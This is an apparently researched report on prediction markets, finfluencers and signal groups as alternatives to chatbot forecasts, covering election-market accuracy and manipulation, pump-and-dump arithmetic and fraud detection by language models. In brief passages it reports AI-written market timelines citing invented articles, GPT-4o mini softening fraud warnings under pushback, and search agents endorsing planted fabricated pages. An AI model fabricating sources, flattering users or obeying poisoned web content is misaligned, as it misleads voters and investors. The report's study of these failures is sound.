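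Using prediction markets as a source of information carries a risk, because someone looking for a probability ends up on a site that takes bets. *How Prediction Markets Are Becoming an Information Source for US Voters* (Bashir, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 likely voters in which more than a third used prediction markets. About 19% of all respondents looked at odds without betting, so a sizeable minority had presumably bet. Paradigm, an investment firm with a stake in Kalshi, sponsored the survey.

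### How a price becomes a probability

A contract on Troy Jackson in Maine's Senate race paid $1 if he won and nothing if he lost. Suppose it cost 65 cents. A trader who put his chance at *q* expected to make

*q* − 0.65

dollars on each contract. Anyone who thought Jackson had a better than 65% chance had a reason to buy, and anyone who thought his chance was lower had a reason to sell. The price settles where the two sides balance, so people read 65 cents as a 65% chance.

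That reading is only approximate, because people with more money have more say. In a standard simplified model, where traders bet to grow their money as fast as possible in the long run, the price is an average of their estimates weighted by their money:

price = (*m*₁*q*₁ + *m*₂*q*₂ + …) / (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + …)

Here *m* is each trader's money and *q* is that trader's estimate. If 90 people with $10 each think a candidate has a 50% chance, and one person with $10,000 thinks it is 70%, the price is 68 cents.

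The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) reports that 1% of wallets (trading accounts) controlled 68% of trading volume in the election markets it studied. This concentration may not hurt accuracy, since a big trader may know more than everyone else. An anonymous French trader made more than $80 million by betting on Donald Trump in 2024.

A market price, such as 65 cents, is a kind of hedged forecast, but it comes without reasons. In Ohio's 7th congressional district, Kalshi's odds moved from the Republican incumbent towards his Democratic opponent after wide coverage of domestic violence allegations. In WVXU's *Prediction markets, polls took different paths to the right answers* (2026), political scientist Robert Alexander said the coverage could have been a factor but wouldn't claim to know exactly why the odds had moved.

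Polymarket has tried to fill this gap with AI-written timelines of the news behind its prices. The *Columbia Journalism Review* found that the timelines included invented articles, links to the wrong pages and a campaign announcement that never happened. One timeline stated that Pete Buttigieg had withdrawn from the 2028 presidential race, and cited an Associated Press article that doesn't exist. The odds may still have been reasonable, since traders can get their news elsewhere. But the timelines could have misled a voter who wanted to know why a candidate was ahead, just as a bad chatbot answer could.

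### The record before the midterms

Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University studied more than 2,500 markets from the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. They found that 93% of the markets on PredictIt, an older exchange, predicted the right outcome, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. The exchanges listed different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gaps. Prices for the same outcome also differed between exchanges. Such price differences shouldn't last long if traders use their information well.

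Betting markets favoured some losing candidates in the 2026 primaries. Fortune (2026) reports that they gave Spencer Pratt, a reality-TV personality, about a 75% chance of getting through the first round of the Los Angeles mayoral election, but he came third. Kalshi gave Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky a similar chance in his primary, which he lost. A few such cases are weak evidence that the odds were inaccurate, because even when odds are accurate, candidates with a 75% chance lose about one time in four.

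The Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, examined Kalshi's odds from the day before each of 645 primaries. In the contests it classed as competitive, underdogs won roughly 30% more often than the odds implied, according to HR NEWS's *Betting on the Ballot*. If the odds gave underdogs a 20% chance on average, for example, they won about 26% of the time, a difference of six percentage points.

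The finding also depends on how the group decided which primaries were competitive. If it used the final margin, it would have left out the favourites who won easily, and any forecaster would look overconfident in the races that remained. Still, overconfidence seems most plausible in primaries, since they get fewer polls and voters can't rely on party labels.

### The November midterms

After the midterms, both companies announced that their forecasts had been about 98% accurate. Boniello's *Nate Silver Brawls With Kalshi CEO Over Who Deserves Credit* reprints a post by Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, who wrote that its favourites had won 479 of the first 487 races. UA.News' *Kalshi claims 98% accuracy in US election forecasts* cites Ross Dalke, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who objected that the early count covered only races that already had a winner, which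 may have been the easier ones, and that many races were predictable long before election day.

Kalshi's record supports the second objection. Three months before the vote, its favourites were right in 384 of 409 House races (94%), according to WGCU's *Prediction markets gambled on political bets for the general election* (2026). The day before the vote, they were right in 395 (97%), a gain of only 11 races, because most seats are safe for one party.

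The closer Senate races are a better test. Jaime, in *How accurately did polling, Polymarket data predict 2026 election results?*, gives Polymarket's odds and a polling average for eight contests, which included one comfortable win:

| Senate race | Lead in the polling average | Polymarket's chance for the Democrat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | Democrat by 8.6 points | 95% | Democrat by 18 |
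| Michigan | Democrat by 2.6 | 70% | Democrat by 6.8 |
| Ohio | Democrat by 2.4 | 70% | Democrat by 4.8 |
| Texas | Democrat by 2.2 | 67% | Democrat by 12.1 |
| Maine | Democrat by 1.6 | 65% | Democrat won |
| Kansas | Democrat by 4.1 | 61.5% | Democrat by 4.8 |
| Iowa | Republican by 0.1 | about 41% | Democrat by 4.1 |
| South Carolina | Republican by 2.6 | 32% | Democrat by 4.4 |

If these odds were right, the favourites should have won between five and six of the eight races, and they won six. The odds have an average Brier score of 0.17, which is better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. The market wasn't overconfident on this small sample.

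But the odds also implied about five Democratic wins, and there were eight. Polls underestimated the Democrats almost everywhere, and traders didn't correct for it nearly enough. Sean Ewing, a political scientist quoted by WGCU, thinks markets and polls often agree because bettors read the polls. A shared error like this one can skew the odds in many races in the same direction.

The market and the polling average also had the same favourite in all eight races, so someone who wanted to know only the likely winner would have got the same answer from either.

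The market did add a probability, which is easy to confuse with a share of the vote. Jaime's article confuses the two when it describes Talarico's 48.5% in the Texas polls as a "48.5% chance". A reader might then think that he trailed in the polls and led only in the market, although he led in both.

Bell, a website that tracks both exchanges, puts the favourites' success rate at 85.9% across elections that both covered, with a Brier score of 0.08 a day before the vote. That success rate is lower than the companies' 98% figure, but the two cover different elections, so the markets didn't necessarily do worse than the companies claim. According to a New York Times review that WGCU cites, the markets did better as the vote approached but were no better than the polls for most of the campaign.

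### Small markets and large trades

These results come mostly from races that attracted a lot of money. Pew Research Center's *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026) counted around 34,000 election markets with any trading in 2026, up from about 2,300 in 2024. Nearly half had less than $1,000 of trading, and 3% of the markets accounted for 90% of all the trading.

Prices in small betting markets are cheap to move. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a candidate wins a minor House race trades at 40 cents, and sellers are offering 50 contracts at each price from 41 to 60 cents. Someone can buy all 1,000 for $505, which raises the price to 60 cents. If the candidate's real chance is still 40%, those contracts are worth $400 on average, so the buyer has spent about $105 to make the candidate's chance look 20 points higher. In a market a thousand times larger, doing the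 same would cost about $105,000.

The markets' defenders reply that if one trader distorts a price, others will correct it. If a candidate's contract trades at 60 cents, anyone who believes the real chance is 40% can expect to profit by betting against the candidate, which pushes the price back down. Kalshi claims that a million-dollar trade moved its odds for only nine seconds. That is plausible in a busy market, and a chatbot would be unlikely to quote the odds during those nine seconds. But a correction requires someone to notice the price and care enough to trade, so Kalshi's claim offers little reassurance about a market that has attracted $800 in total.

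Many of the smallest markets concern questions that few voters would ask. By the end of September, only 16% of the congressional markets were about who would win, and 58% were about the margin, according to KSL's *Inside the booming market for US midterm election bets*. The odds on the Maine Senate race have a great deal of money behind them, which makes them expensive to manipulate, but a single trader may have set the odds on a safe House seat or an obscure primary a week ago.

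Someone can also move a price without placing a large bet, for example by publishing a fake poll that persuades honest traders to move it. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) describes concern about this after a fake poll appeared during the campaign. It quotes Amanda Fischer of Better Markets, a financial reform group, who calls the markets "very easily manipulated". Kalshi has suspended a handful of candidates for betting on their own races, and it blocks politicians and campaign workers from trading on elections. Polymarket says it uses surveillance designed for political markets.

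Even a price that nobody has manipulated can cause trouble if people can't explain it. Good Authority, a political science website, describes a hypothetical scenario from the researcher Andy Hall in which the odds for JD Vance suddenly rise shortly before the 2028 presidential election. CNN, which actually has a partnership with Kalshi, covers the rise in detail, and Democrats call the market rigged. By the time anyone works out who was trading, millions of people have seen the odds, and odds can affect turnout. A chatbot that quotes live odds could spread the same number.

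### Paid promotion

Unlike polling averages, prediction markets earn money when people trade, which gives them a reason to attract attention. They pay influencers to bring in customers, so a voter may first see the odds in a sponsored video.

The companies don't fully control what these influencers post. In 2026 Kalshi asked some of them to take down posts that spread election misinformation, including a video that alleged cheating in California. Polymarket withdrew its sponsorship from posts by two creators and asked them to remove the paid-partnership labels. Without the labels, people who see the posts later have no sign that they began as advertisements.

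People who look for a forecast on social media may see Kalshi's price for the Maine race with a misleading story attached. Following a chatbot's link to Kalshi's own page mostly avoids this, since the page shows a price and a chart.

### Published forecasts

People can also consult forecasts from statisticians or news organisations. These usually combine polls with other evidence, such as past results, and give a probability, much as a betting market does.

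Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, compares several of them with the markets. Morris runs FiftyPlusOne, so he is grading his own work. The final chances of a Democratic majority were:

| Source | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 79% |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 82% |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 76% |
| Kalshi | 94% | 75.5% |
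| *The Economist* | 92–93% | 52% |

Democrats won both chambers, so the forecasts most confident of that result scored best. For the Senate, Silver Bulletin had a Brier score of 0.032, Polymarket 0.056 and Kalshi 0.060. But each score is based on a single outcome. If the Democrats had not won the Senate, Silver Bulletin would have scored 0.67 and *The Economist* 0.27, and the ranking would have reversed.

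Morris also reports that FiftyPlusOne's forecast of who would control Congress beat Kalshi's on all 95 days from the start of August. Those aren't 95 separate tests, because a forecast that always gives the eventual winner a slightly higher chance will win every day. His race-by-race comparison is more informative. FiftyPlusOne beat Kalshi on 94 of the 95 days in the Senate races, but the markets were slightly ahead in the House races for much of the summer. All these comparisons come from one election in which almost every surprise favoured the same party.

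Nate Silver, who founded Silver Bulletin, made a similar case against Mansour after the vote. He argued that polls and models had pointed to the result, and that the better models had reached it sooner and with more confidence than the markets. Markets also influence models, since Decision Desk HQ, an election-results company, uses market prices as one input to its forecast. Its numbers still differed from the markets' in Ohio's Senate race. WVXU found that Kalshi's odds for the Democrat, Sherrod Brown, reached 70.3% on November 1, while Decision Desk HQ never put him above 57% over the same period.

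Published forecasts have a clearer advantage when they go wrong, because their makers can explain the mistake. In *A post mortem of our election model*, Rosenheck explains why *The Economist* underestimated the Democrats. Its model is designed to predict the direction of the polls' error, and usually assumes that the party ahead in national polls will do worse than those polls suggest. It also uses the share of undecided voters, and a change in national polling sharply moved its forecast in the last two weeks while barely affecting other models. A reader who knew this before the vote could have decided how far to trust the 52%. Nobody can explain Kalshi's 75.5% in the same way, because it came from thousands of traders with their own reasons.

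Even careful sources can disagree widely. On the eve of the election, a voter looking up the Democrats' chances in the Senate could have found 52%, 76% or 82%, all from well-known forecasters or markets. A chatbot that quoted only one of these figures would have left the voter unaware of the disagreement.

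## Investment questions, finfluencers and signal groups

Someone who wants to know whether a share will rise can turn to a finfluencer (a social media personality who gives investment tips) or join a signal group (a chat channel or app that tells subscribers when to buy and sell). Both offer definite answers, while a chatbot usually lists things that could move the price. An investor who wanted a yes or no may find that list almost as frustrating as a refusal.

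### Where investors get their ideas

The most detailed American figures come from a 2024 survey by the education foundation of FINRA, the body that oversees brokerage firms. The survey covered 2,861 people with investments outside their retirement accounts. Lin, Bumcrot and colleagues (2025) report in *Investors in the United States* that 26% made investment decisions based on finfluencers' recommendations. The share was 61% among investors under 35 and 6% among those 55 and over. Only 4% of all respondents used these recommendations frequently. Traditional sources were still much more widely used overall, with 75% relying on research from their brokerage firm and 69% on a financial professional.

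That survey's list of sources didn't include chatbots. Four other surveys covered AI, but their questions and respondents differed. The FINRA Foundation's *What Matters to Consumers When Assessing Information for Financial Decision Making* (2025) asked people where they got information about managing money. Transamerica, a financial services company, asked a similar question in a survey described in PLANADVISER's *What Advisers Can Learn From ‘Finfluencers’*. The investment company Fidelity asked what informed people's investment decisions, according to Professional Paraplanner's *One in four retail investors turn to AI to support financial decisions* (2026). In *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information*, Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024) asked investors whether they used generative AI to make sense of financial information.

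| Survey | People asked | Used AI | Used social media or influencers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA Foundation | American consumers | 4% | 24% (social media) |
| Transamerica | 10,015 American adults | 11% | 11% (influencers) |
| Fidelity | British private investors | 23% | 15% (both) |
| Blankespoor and colleagues | 2,175 private investors | nearly half | – |

Estimates range from 4% to nearly half, so it isn't clear whether chatbots or finfluencers reach more investors. Part of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions asked, since many people who manage a household budget never buy shares. The lowest estimate comes from the source with the least commercial interest.

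No survey in this report counts the members of signal groups. The closest figures are from Lin and colleagues, who found that 8% of investors used WhatsApp for investing information, 6% used Discord and 5% used Telegram. Those figures include harmless chats between friends and exclude anyone who gets signals from a trading app. ThinkAdvisor's *How Social Media's Influence on Investing Is Evolving* (2025) describes investing chat groups as places where people share ideas and develop strategies, which can lead many of them to trade together.

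Many people use several of these sources at once. In *Finfluencer Followers and Social Media Scrollers*, Ko, Green and colleagues (2026) analysed the same 2024 survey and found that finfluencer followers used an average of 7.5 out of ten other sources, compared with 4.2 for everyone else. Followers were also slightly more likely to use a financial professional (77% compared with 70%). Among followers who also used social media groups or message boards, 29% got investing information on WhatsApp and 20% on Telegram. Some of this overlap may come from people who say yes to most survey questions, but the results suggest that finfluencers are usually not their followers' only source.

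### Whether refusals send people to finfluencers

No known survey covers whether investors turned to finfluencers or signal groups after a chatbot declined to answer. Indirect evidence suggests that most of the audience was already using such sources before ChatGPT's release. In 2021, 30% of American investors relied on social media groups or message boards, compared with 29% in 2024. If many people had turned to social media because of refusals, the share should have risen, unless chatbots had drawn a similar number away.

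There are some signs that influencer use has grown since then. IFA Magazine's *One in four UK retail investors now use AI* reports that 15% of British investors in Fidelity's 2026 survey looked to social media and influencers, and that 11% had used investment influencers a year earlier. The later figure seems to cover a broader category, so the real increase may be smaller.

People also follow finfluencers for reasons that have little to do with forecasts. Ko and colleagues found that 65% of followers invested partly for entertainment and 64% partly as a social activity, compared with 19% and 12% of other investors. Nearly half of followers agreed that people like them aren't usually investors, about twice the share among non-followers. A chatbot that always gave share-price forecasts when asked wouldn't offer the same companionship, so many followers would probably keep watching finfluencers.

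When a chatbot declines to forecast, someone who already uses many sources mostly just gives the others more weight. Suppose an investor relies equally on a chatbot and seven other sources, one of them a finfluencer. If the chatbot stops giving forecasts, the finfluencer's share of the investor's information rises from an eighth to a seventh. But if an investor relies equally on a chatbot and a signal group, with no other sources, the group's share rises from half to all.

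When a chatbot declines to forecast, investors may be left with sources they trust less. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), surveyed 666 investors aged 18 to 40. According to *Charlotte Hill Discusses FCA Findings on Young Investors*, a page from the law firm Katten, 56% trusted AI tools for investment help, compared with 46% for the press and 29% for influencers. These figures support the idea that people give a chatbot's forecast more weight than a tip from social media.

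Financial Planning Today's *FCA finds young investors put their trust in AI* reports that 73% of the same investors knew AI could be inaccurate, but 38% thought it was acceptable to invest based on AI's answers alone.

### How good finfluencers' tips are

The largest study of tipsters' accuracy is Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues (2024), in *Finfluencers*. It uses 72 million posts by more than 29,000 people on StockTwits, a social network for discussing shares. The researchers estimated each person's alpha, which is the return from following their tips beyond what the market and the risks involved would explain. Someone can have a high alpha for a while by luck, so they treated the measured figure as a sum:

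measured alpha = true alpha + luck

They assumed that luck follows a bell curve, and that true alpha is positive for skilled tipsters, zero for unskilled ones, and negative for a group they call "antiskilled". They then worked out which mix of the three groups best fitted the data:

| Type of tipster | Share | Monthly return from following the tips, after allowing for risk |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 28% | up to +2.6% |
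| Unskilled | 17% | 0% |
| Antiskilled | 55% | −2.3% |

Followers of most tipsters would therefore have done better to ignore them. If a gap of 2.3% a month lasted for a year, a follower would be about 24% behind. Antiskilled tipsters tended to recommend shares that had recently risen and that other people were already excited about. A burst of posts by the less skilled tipsters often came near a peak, just before the price fell. Skilled tipsters were more willing to go against the news and the crowd.

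The skilled tipsters also had fewer followers. They posted less often, and frequent posting seemed to attract more followers than accuracy did. An investor who chose the most popular tipster would therefore tend to do worse than one who chose at random.

These results don't necessarily apply to today's finfluencers on YouTube or TikTok. The posts date from July 2013 to January 2017, according to a summary by LeCompte. The study counts anyone who posted on StockTwits as a finfluencer, including people with tiny followings. It also measures what someone would have earned by following the tips, not what followers actually earned. The type of platform seems to matter too. Kakhbod and colleagues cite a study of Seeking Alpha, whose contributors are closer to professional analysts, in which 56% of authors predicted share returns correctly.

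### How good chatbots' picks are

*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), by two researchers at Spain's securities regulator, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity on future share prices, so the chatbots couldn't have known the results. At the start of each month from April 2025 to January 2026, each chatbot scored the 35 companies in Spain's main share index on how likely they were to beat it. The researchers then calculated the return from buying the five highest-scoring shares and betting against the five lowest.

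They prompted the chatbot in three ways. In the simple version, they told it to act as a financial manager and score the shares using any method. In the detailed version, they gave it a formula covering factors such as valuation, growth and debt. In the supervised version, a person also checked the working and had the chatbot correct its mistakes.

| Version | Average monthly return above the index | Shares correctly predicted to beat or trail the index |
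|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.35% | 55.4% |
| Detailed | 2.24% | 57.9% |
| Supervised | 3.04% | 57.1% |

The simple version is closest to what an ordinary investor would type, and its gain was statistically indistinguishable from zero. ChatGPT's picks trailed the index by 0.7% a month, though that could also have been due to chance.

The supervised result looks too good to last. Beating the index by 3.04% a month comes to about 43% a year, which hardly any professional investor sustains. The test covered only ten months and one country's largest companies, and each portfolio held ten positions. The supervised sessions could also run past the first trading day of the month, so a supervisor might have known how prices had started to move, even though the rules allowed only earlier information.

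Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk also recorded the mistakes behind the scores. One chatbot used the accounts of the wrong company, Amadeus Fire, instead of those of the Spanish travel technology firm Amadeus IT Group. Another error was a closing price that was not in the data. A chatbot also gave every bank the same score of 0.85 instead of assessing each one. The explanations still read well, so a casual investor would have had little reason to check them. Such errors became less common over the ten months but had not disappeared by January 2026.

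Chatbots can also seem to tailor their advice to a person's situation more than they do. Ross and Lo (2026) found in *One Size Fits None* that the portfolios GPT models suggested depended mainly on how much risk clients said they could tolerate.

On this evidence, a chatbot's picks roughly match the index, while the tips of a typical StockTwits user do considerably worse. The two studies cover different countries and decades, so the size of the gap is uncertain. An investor who switches from a chatbot to a popular tipster is probably worse off, but one who gives up on forecasts and buys an index fund loses little or nothing by doing so.

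### Disclaimers and incentives

Finfluencers seldom give disclaimers or warn about risk. Ghadafi and Andriotis (2026), in *UK Finfluencers on TikTok*, examined 13,215 videos that 71 British accounts posted between April and September 2024. They searched the descriptions, hashtags and available transcripts for such statements and found them in 215 videos, or 1.6%.

That figure overstates the problem somewhat. Nearly half the videos were about starting a business or earning extra money, where a warning about share prices would be irrelevant. Among videos about trading currencies and cryptocurrencies, 4.7% included a warning. Only about a third of the videos had transcripts, and the search could not detect warnings shown only as on-screen text. But explicit disclaimers were still uncommon when the researchers returned to the same accounts between October 2025 and March 2026.

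A video can include a disclaimer without hedging its forecast. A speaker who says "not financial advice" is declining responsibility, but viewers still don't know whether the tip has a 55% or a 95% chance of paying off. Chatbots' disclaimers also leave out the odds, although chatbots usually do explain what could go wrong.

Finfluencers and AI companies differ more in their incentives. A finfluencer who owns a share gains when followers buy it, and social media platforms reward posts that hold attention, accurate or not. OpenAI and Google gain nothing when a particular small company's shares rise, but they benefit from keeping users satisfied, which could lead their models to agree with investors who have already made up their minds.

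In November 2024, IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, published a consultation report on finfluencers. In 2026 the FCA led an international crackdown that found more than 1,200 unlawful financial promotions on social media, according to IFA Magazine. The FCA's count shows that unlawful promotions are easy to find, but calculating a rate would require knowing how many promotions the regulators checked.

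### How a signal group can take its members' money

In December 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, charged eight social media influencers over an alleged $100 million stock manipulation scheme. According to the SEC's announcement, which Kakhbod and colleagues cite, the influencers promoted the scheme on Discord and Twitter.

The usual method, known as a pump and dump, turns the self-fulfilling forecast into a business. With invented numbers, it works like this:

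1. The organiser of a signal group quietly buys 100,000 shares in a small company at $2 each, for $200,000.
2. The organiser tells the group's 500 members that the price is going to $5.
3. Members rush to buy and the price climbs. The organiser sells them all 100,000 shares at an average of $2.50, for $250,000.
4. The buying stops and the price falls back to $2.

The members have paid $250,000 for shares worth $200,000. Their $50,000 loss, an average of $100 each, is the organiser's profit. A few members who sell quickly may also make money, and their screenshots help recruit people for the next round.

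The organiser of this scheme makes the forecast to move the price. This requires no knowledge of the company, as long as enough members act on the message at the same time. Even a small group, with a tiny audience compared with ChatGPT's, can move the price of a thinly traded share.

In other schemes, the operator never trades. Suppose 100 people each deposit $1,000 in an app whose operator promises that an AI system will earn them 25% a year. The operator spends $60,000 and invests nothing. A year later, the app shows each person a balance of $1,250. When 20 people withdraw, the operator pays them $25,000 from the remaining $40,000, and these payouts attract new customers. The app still shows the other 80 people balances totaling $100,000, but only $15,000 of the original money is left. The scheme fails when that money and new deposits can no longer cover withdrawals.

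In the 2024 American survey, half of the respondents said they would invest in something described as having a guaranteed, risk-free return of 25% a year. The share was 72% among finfluencer followers and 42% among other investors.

Followers were also more likely to report real losses. Ko and colleagues found that 16% of followers thought someone had targeted them with an investment fraud in the past year, and 69% of those people had lost money. For other investors the figures were 3% and 26%. Multiplying each pair gives the share of all investors in each group who lost money:

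- followers: 0.16 × 0.69 = 11%
- other investors: 0.03 × 0.26 = 0.8%

The difference is striking, but it rests on few people. Only 6% of the whole sample, about 170 investors, thought they had been targets. The survey also didn't ask whether a finfluencer had promoted the fraud. People who enjoy taking risks may be drawn to both finfluencers and dubious offers, although followers were still more likely to have lost money after the researchers controlled for age and investment knowledge.

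### Whether chatbots recognise a fraud

Chatbots do well at recognising the kind of offer that tempted half of those investors. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, ran 3,360 conversations in which one of seven language models advised a would-be investor on one of 12 offers. In the same study, 1,201 people also acted as advisers. They were members of the public rather than professionals, though most scored high on a financial literacy scale.

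| Type of offer | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by language models |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 13–14% | 0% |
| Legitimate but fairly risky | 41.1% | 0.5% |
| Low-risk, such as an index fund | 78.3% | 44.1% |

The last row shows that the models were cautious about everything, and a model that never endorsed any offer would also score 0% on frauds. But the models could clearly tell the offers apart, since their warnings averaged about 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 5 for the frauds and close to zero for the low-risk funds.

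Powdthavee expected the models to soften their warnings for investors who were already enthusiastic, but they didn't. When the investor pushed back, Claude and Gemini gave slightly stronger warnings, while GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, weakened its warnings by an average of 2.3 points. Models switched to endorsing a fraud in only 9 of 3,350 replies.

A real victim might not get such a clear warning, because the descriptions in the experiment contained the signs of fraud, while someone in a signal group may ask only whether a certain coin will go up. Fraudsters can also publish web pages for chatbots to find. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) placed fabricated pages among the search results given to 13 models. The models endorsed the planted financial claims in 0% to 24% of cases, depending on the model.

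A chatbot can warn about a fraud without forecasting a price. If an investor asks whether a coin will double by Friday, the chatbot can decline to predict the price and still explain that nobody can guarantee such a return. An investor who hears only "I can't predict prices" goes back to the signal group no better informed.

### Britain's advice gap

A change in British rules offers a possible test of where people go when they lose a careful source of advice. From the start of 2013, financial advisers could no longer take commission from the companies whose investments they recommended to private customers, so new customers had to pay for advice themselves. Someone with £100,000 might accept a fee of £500, or 0.5% of their money, but the same fee would take 10% from someone with £5,000, for whom going without advice makes more sense.

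Many British savers now get no professional advice, a shortfall known as the advice gap, and some use chatbots instead. City AM's *Brits increasingly turning to ChatGPT for investment advice* reports a survey of 1,000 adults by the research firm STRAT7, in which 55% had used AI tools for financial guidance over the past year. Those users had invested an average of about £2,350, which would rarely justify an adviser's fee. But 81% of respondents had used banks' websites, so people without an adviser don't necessarily use unreliable sources.

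These figures come from a decade or more after the reform, and cheap trading apps and ChatGPT arrived in between. The figures can't show how many savers lost an adviser because of the new rules, or what those savers did in the following year. The reform is therefore weak evidence about where people go when they lose a source of advice, though the survey suggests that chatbots have become a substitute for advice people can't get elsewhere. If chatbots also decline to advise them, these people have fewer careful sources left.

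Savers who replace an adviser with a chatbot lose some protection, often without realising it. General-purpose chatbots fall outside the FCA's rules, but 44% of the young investors in an FCA survey thought financial information from AI was regulated. About a third wrongly believed Britain's compensation scheme or its financial ombudsman would cover them if AI advice went wrong.

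## When displaced influence is smaller and when it is larger

Investors who turn to a popular tipster when a chatbot declines to give a forecast will probably get worse advice, but their combined effect on the share price may still be smaller than if the chatbot had answered. The size of the effect depends on how many people find another source, how strongly it influences them, and whether the new sources agree with one another. A short calculation with invented numbers shows how these factors combine.

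Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot whether a share will rise. If it tells all of them yes, each buys $100 of the share on average, and $100,000 of new money pushes the price up. If it refuses all of them, the push that remains, as a fraction of the original, is

*d* × *k* × *a*

Here *d* is the displacement rate, and *k* is how strongly a substitute moves a person compared with the chatbot. If *k* = 2, each person trades twice as much as they would have after hearing from the chatbot. Agreement, *a*, is the share of displaced people whose new source points the way the chatbot would have, minus the share whose source points the opposite way. It ranges from 1, when all the sources point the same way as the chatbot, to −1, when they all point the opposite way.

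A refusal reduces the push if the product lies between −1 and 1. A negative product means that the push has changed direction. In the three cases below, 600 of the 1,000 people find another source:

| Where people go | *d* | *k* | *a* | *d* × *k* × *a* | Net buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered tipsters, 60% saying buy and 40% sell | 0.6 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.24 | $24,000 |
| One betting price that everyone checks | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | $60,000 |
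| One dominant, confident source | 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 | $120,000 |

If the investors follow many different tipsters, 360 people buy $200 of the share each and 240 sell $200 each. Most of the trades cancel out, so the push on the price falls by about three-quarters. But the investors may still lose more money. Suppose fees and bad timing cost people 1% of what they trade on the chatbot's answer and 5% of what they trade on a tipster's advice. If the chatbot had answered everyone, they would have lost $1,000 in total. After the refusal, they trade $120,000 and lose $6,000, even though 400 of them don't trade at all.

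Refusing increases the push only in the dominant-source case. When all the substitutes agree with the chatbot, the push increases if *k*, the substitute's sway over each person relative to the chatbot's, is greater than 1/*d*, where *d* is the displacement rate. The substitute must therefore sway each person more than about 1.67 times as strongly as the chatbot at a displacement rate of 60%, and about 3.3 times at 30%.

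### Counting people and counting money

Similar cases leave *d* very uncertain. Only about 8 in 100 conversations continued with the same request after GPT-4 refused it, but four-fifths of the hours people spent on compliant adult sites continued in some form after age checks were introduced.

Counting people can also understate the rate that matters for prices. In the earlier example, 25 of the 100 people still found a forecast, so *d* is 0.25. But those 25 included 15 of the 20 investors. If the investors have similar sums to invest, *d* is 0.75 when measured in money.

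Displaced people also go to different places, so the full calculation adds up the routes:

*d*₁*k*₁*a*₁ + *d*₂*k*₂*a*₂ + …

Suppose a chatbot refuses 100 people. Ten reword the question and get its forecast after all, 15 check a betting price that agrees with it, and five follow tipsters like those in the table. The remaining push is

(0.10 × 1 × 1) + (0.15 × 1 × 1) + (0.05 × 2 × 0.2) = 0.27

The tipsters contribute almost nothing to the total here. The ten people who reworded the question contribute more than a third of it, because each of them still receives all the influence that the refusal was supposed to prevent.

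### Confident and hedged advice

Setting *k* at 2 assumes that a confident tipster sways people twice as much as a chatbot would. Experiments suggest a smaller advantage, and in some comparisons the chatbot is more persuasive.

In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) had 377 people, mostly students, guess strangers' weights from photographs. After a first guess, each participant saw an adviser's estimate and could revise their own. Some advisers were about 95% confident in their estimates and others only about 30%. Without feedback on the adviser's accuracy, participants moved 93% of the way to a confident adviser's estimate and 60% of the way to an unsure adviser's. Whether the advice was right made no significant difference. Dividing 93 by 60 gives a *k* of about 1.55.

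People seem to reward confidence in share forecasts too. In three experiments in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004), students compared two fictional financial advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and the other overconfident, and tended to prefer the overconfident one. Wake Forest University (2001) reports that two-thirds would rather have hired that adviser.

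An adviser can state uncertainty without sounding unsure. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) ran 11 studies with 4,806 people. Participants rated advisers lower when they said they were "not sure", but not when they gave a probability or a range of outcomes. The one exception, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was that people disliked it when a confident-seeming adviser added "probably".

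*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...* (2023), by the same pair, then tested whether people act on such advice. In the study, 17,615 people made predictions for money, mostly about sports results, and then saw a forecast, usually from a statistical model. Adding a range to the forecast's best guess made people about 3 percentage points more likely to choose it over their own prediction.

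These results and the photograph experiment conflict less than they seem to. An adviser who thinks a man weighs about 165 pounds could claim 30% confidence that he weighs between 160 and 170, or almost 90% confidence that he weighs between 145 and 185. Both claims can describe the same belief, but only the narrow one sounds unsure. Sah and colleagues' unsure advisers made narrow claims, while the sports forecasts came with wide ranges. A chatbot that gives a likely range for Jackson's vote share may therefore persuade people about as well as one that names him as the winner. The effect of saying "Jackson has a 55% chance" is harder to judge, because there is no accurate way to sound more confident about who will win a close race.

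Hedging may affect *d* as well as *k*. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, showed bilingual participants the openings of AI answers to hard geography questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. In English, participants relied on strongly worded answers about 66% of the time, and on hedged ones less often. Unlike the answer to a geography question, next year's share price can't be looked up, so someone who searches for it after a hedged reply may find a tipster's prediction.

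Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that less reflective people treat high confidence as a sign of expertise, while more reflective people tend to see it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation is fairly certain. A tipster who always sounds certain may therefore put off more reflective people and be left with the audience most swayed by certainty.

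### Chatbots against other people

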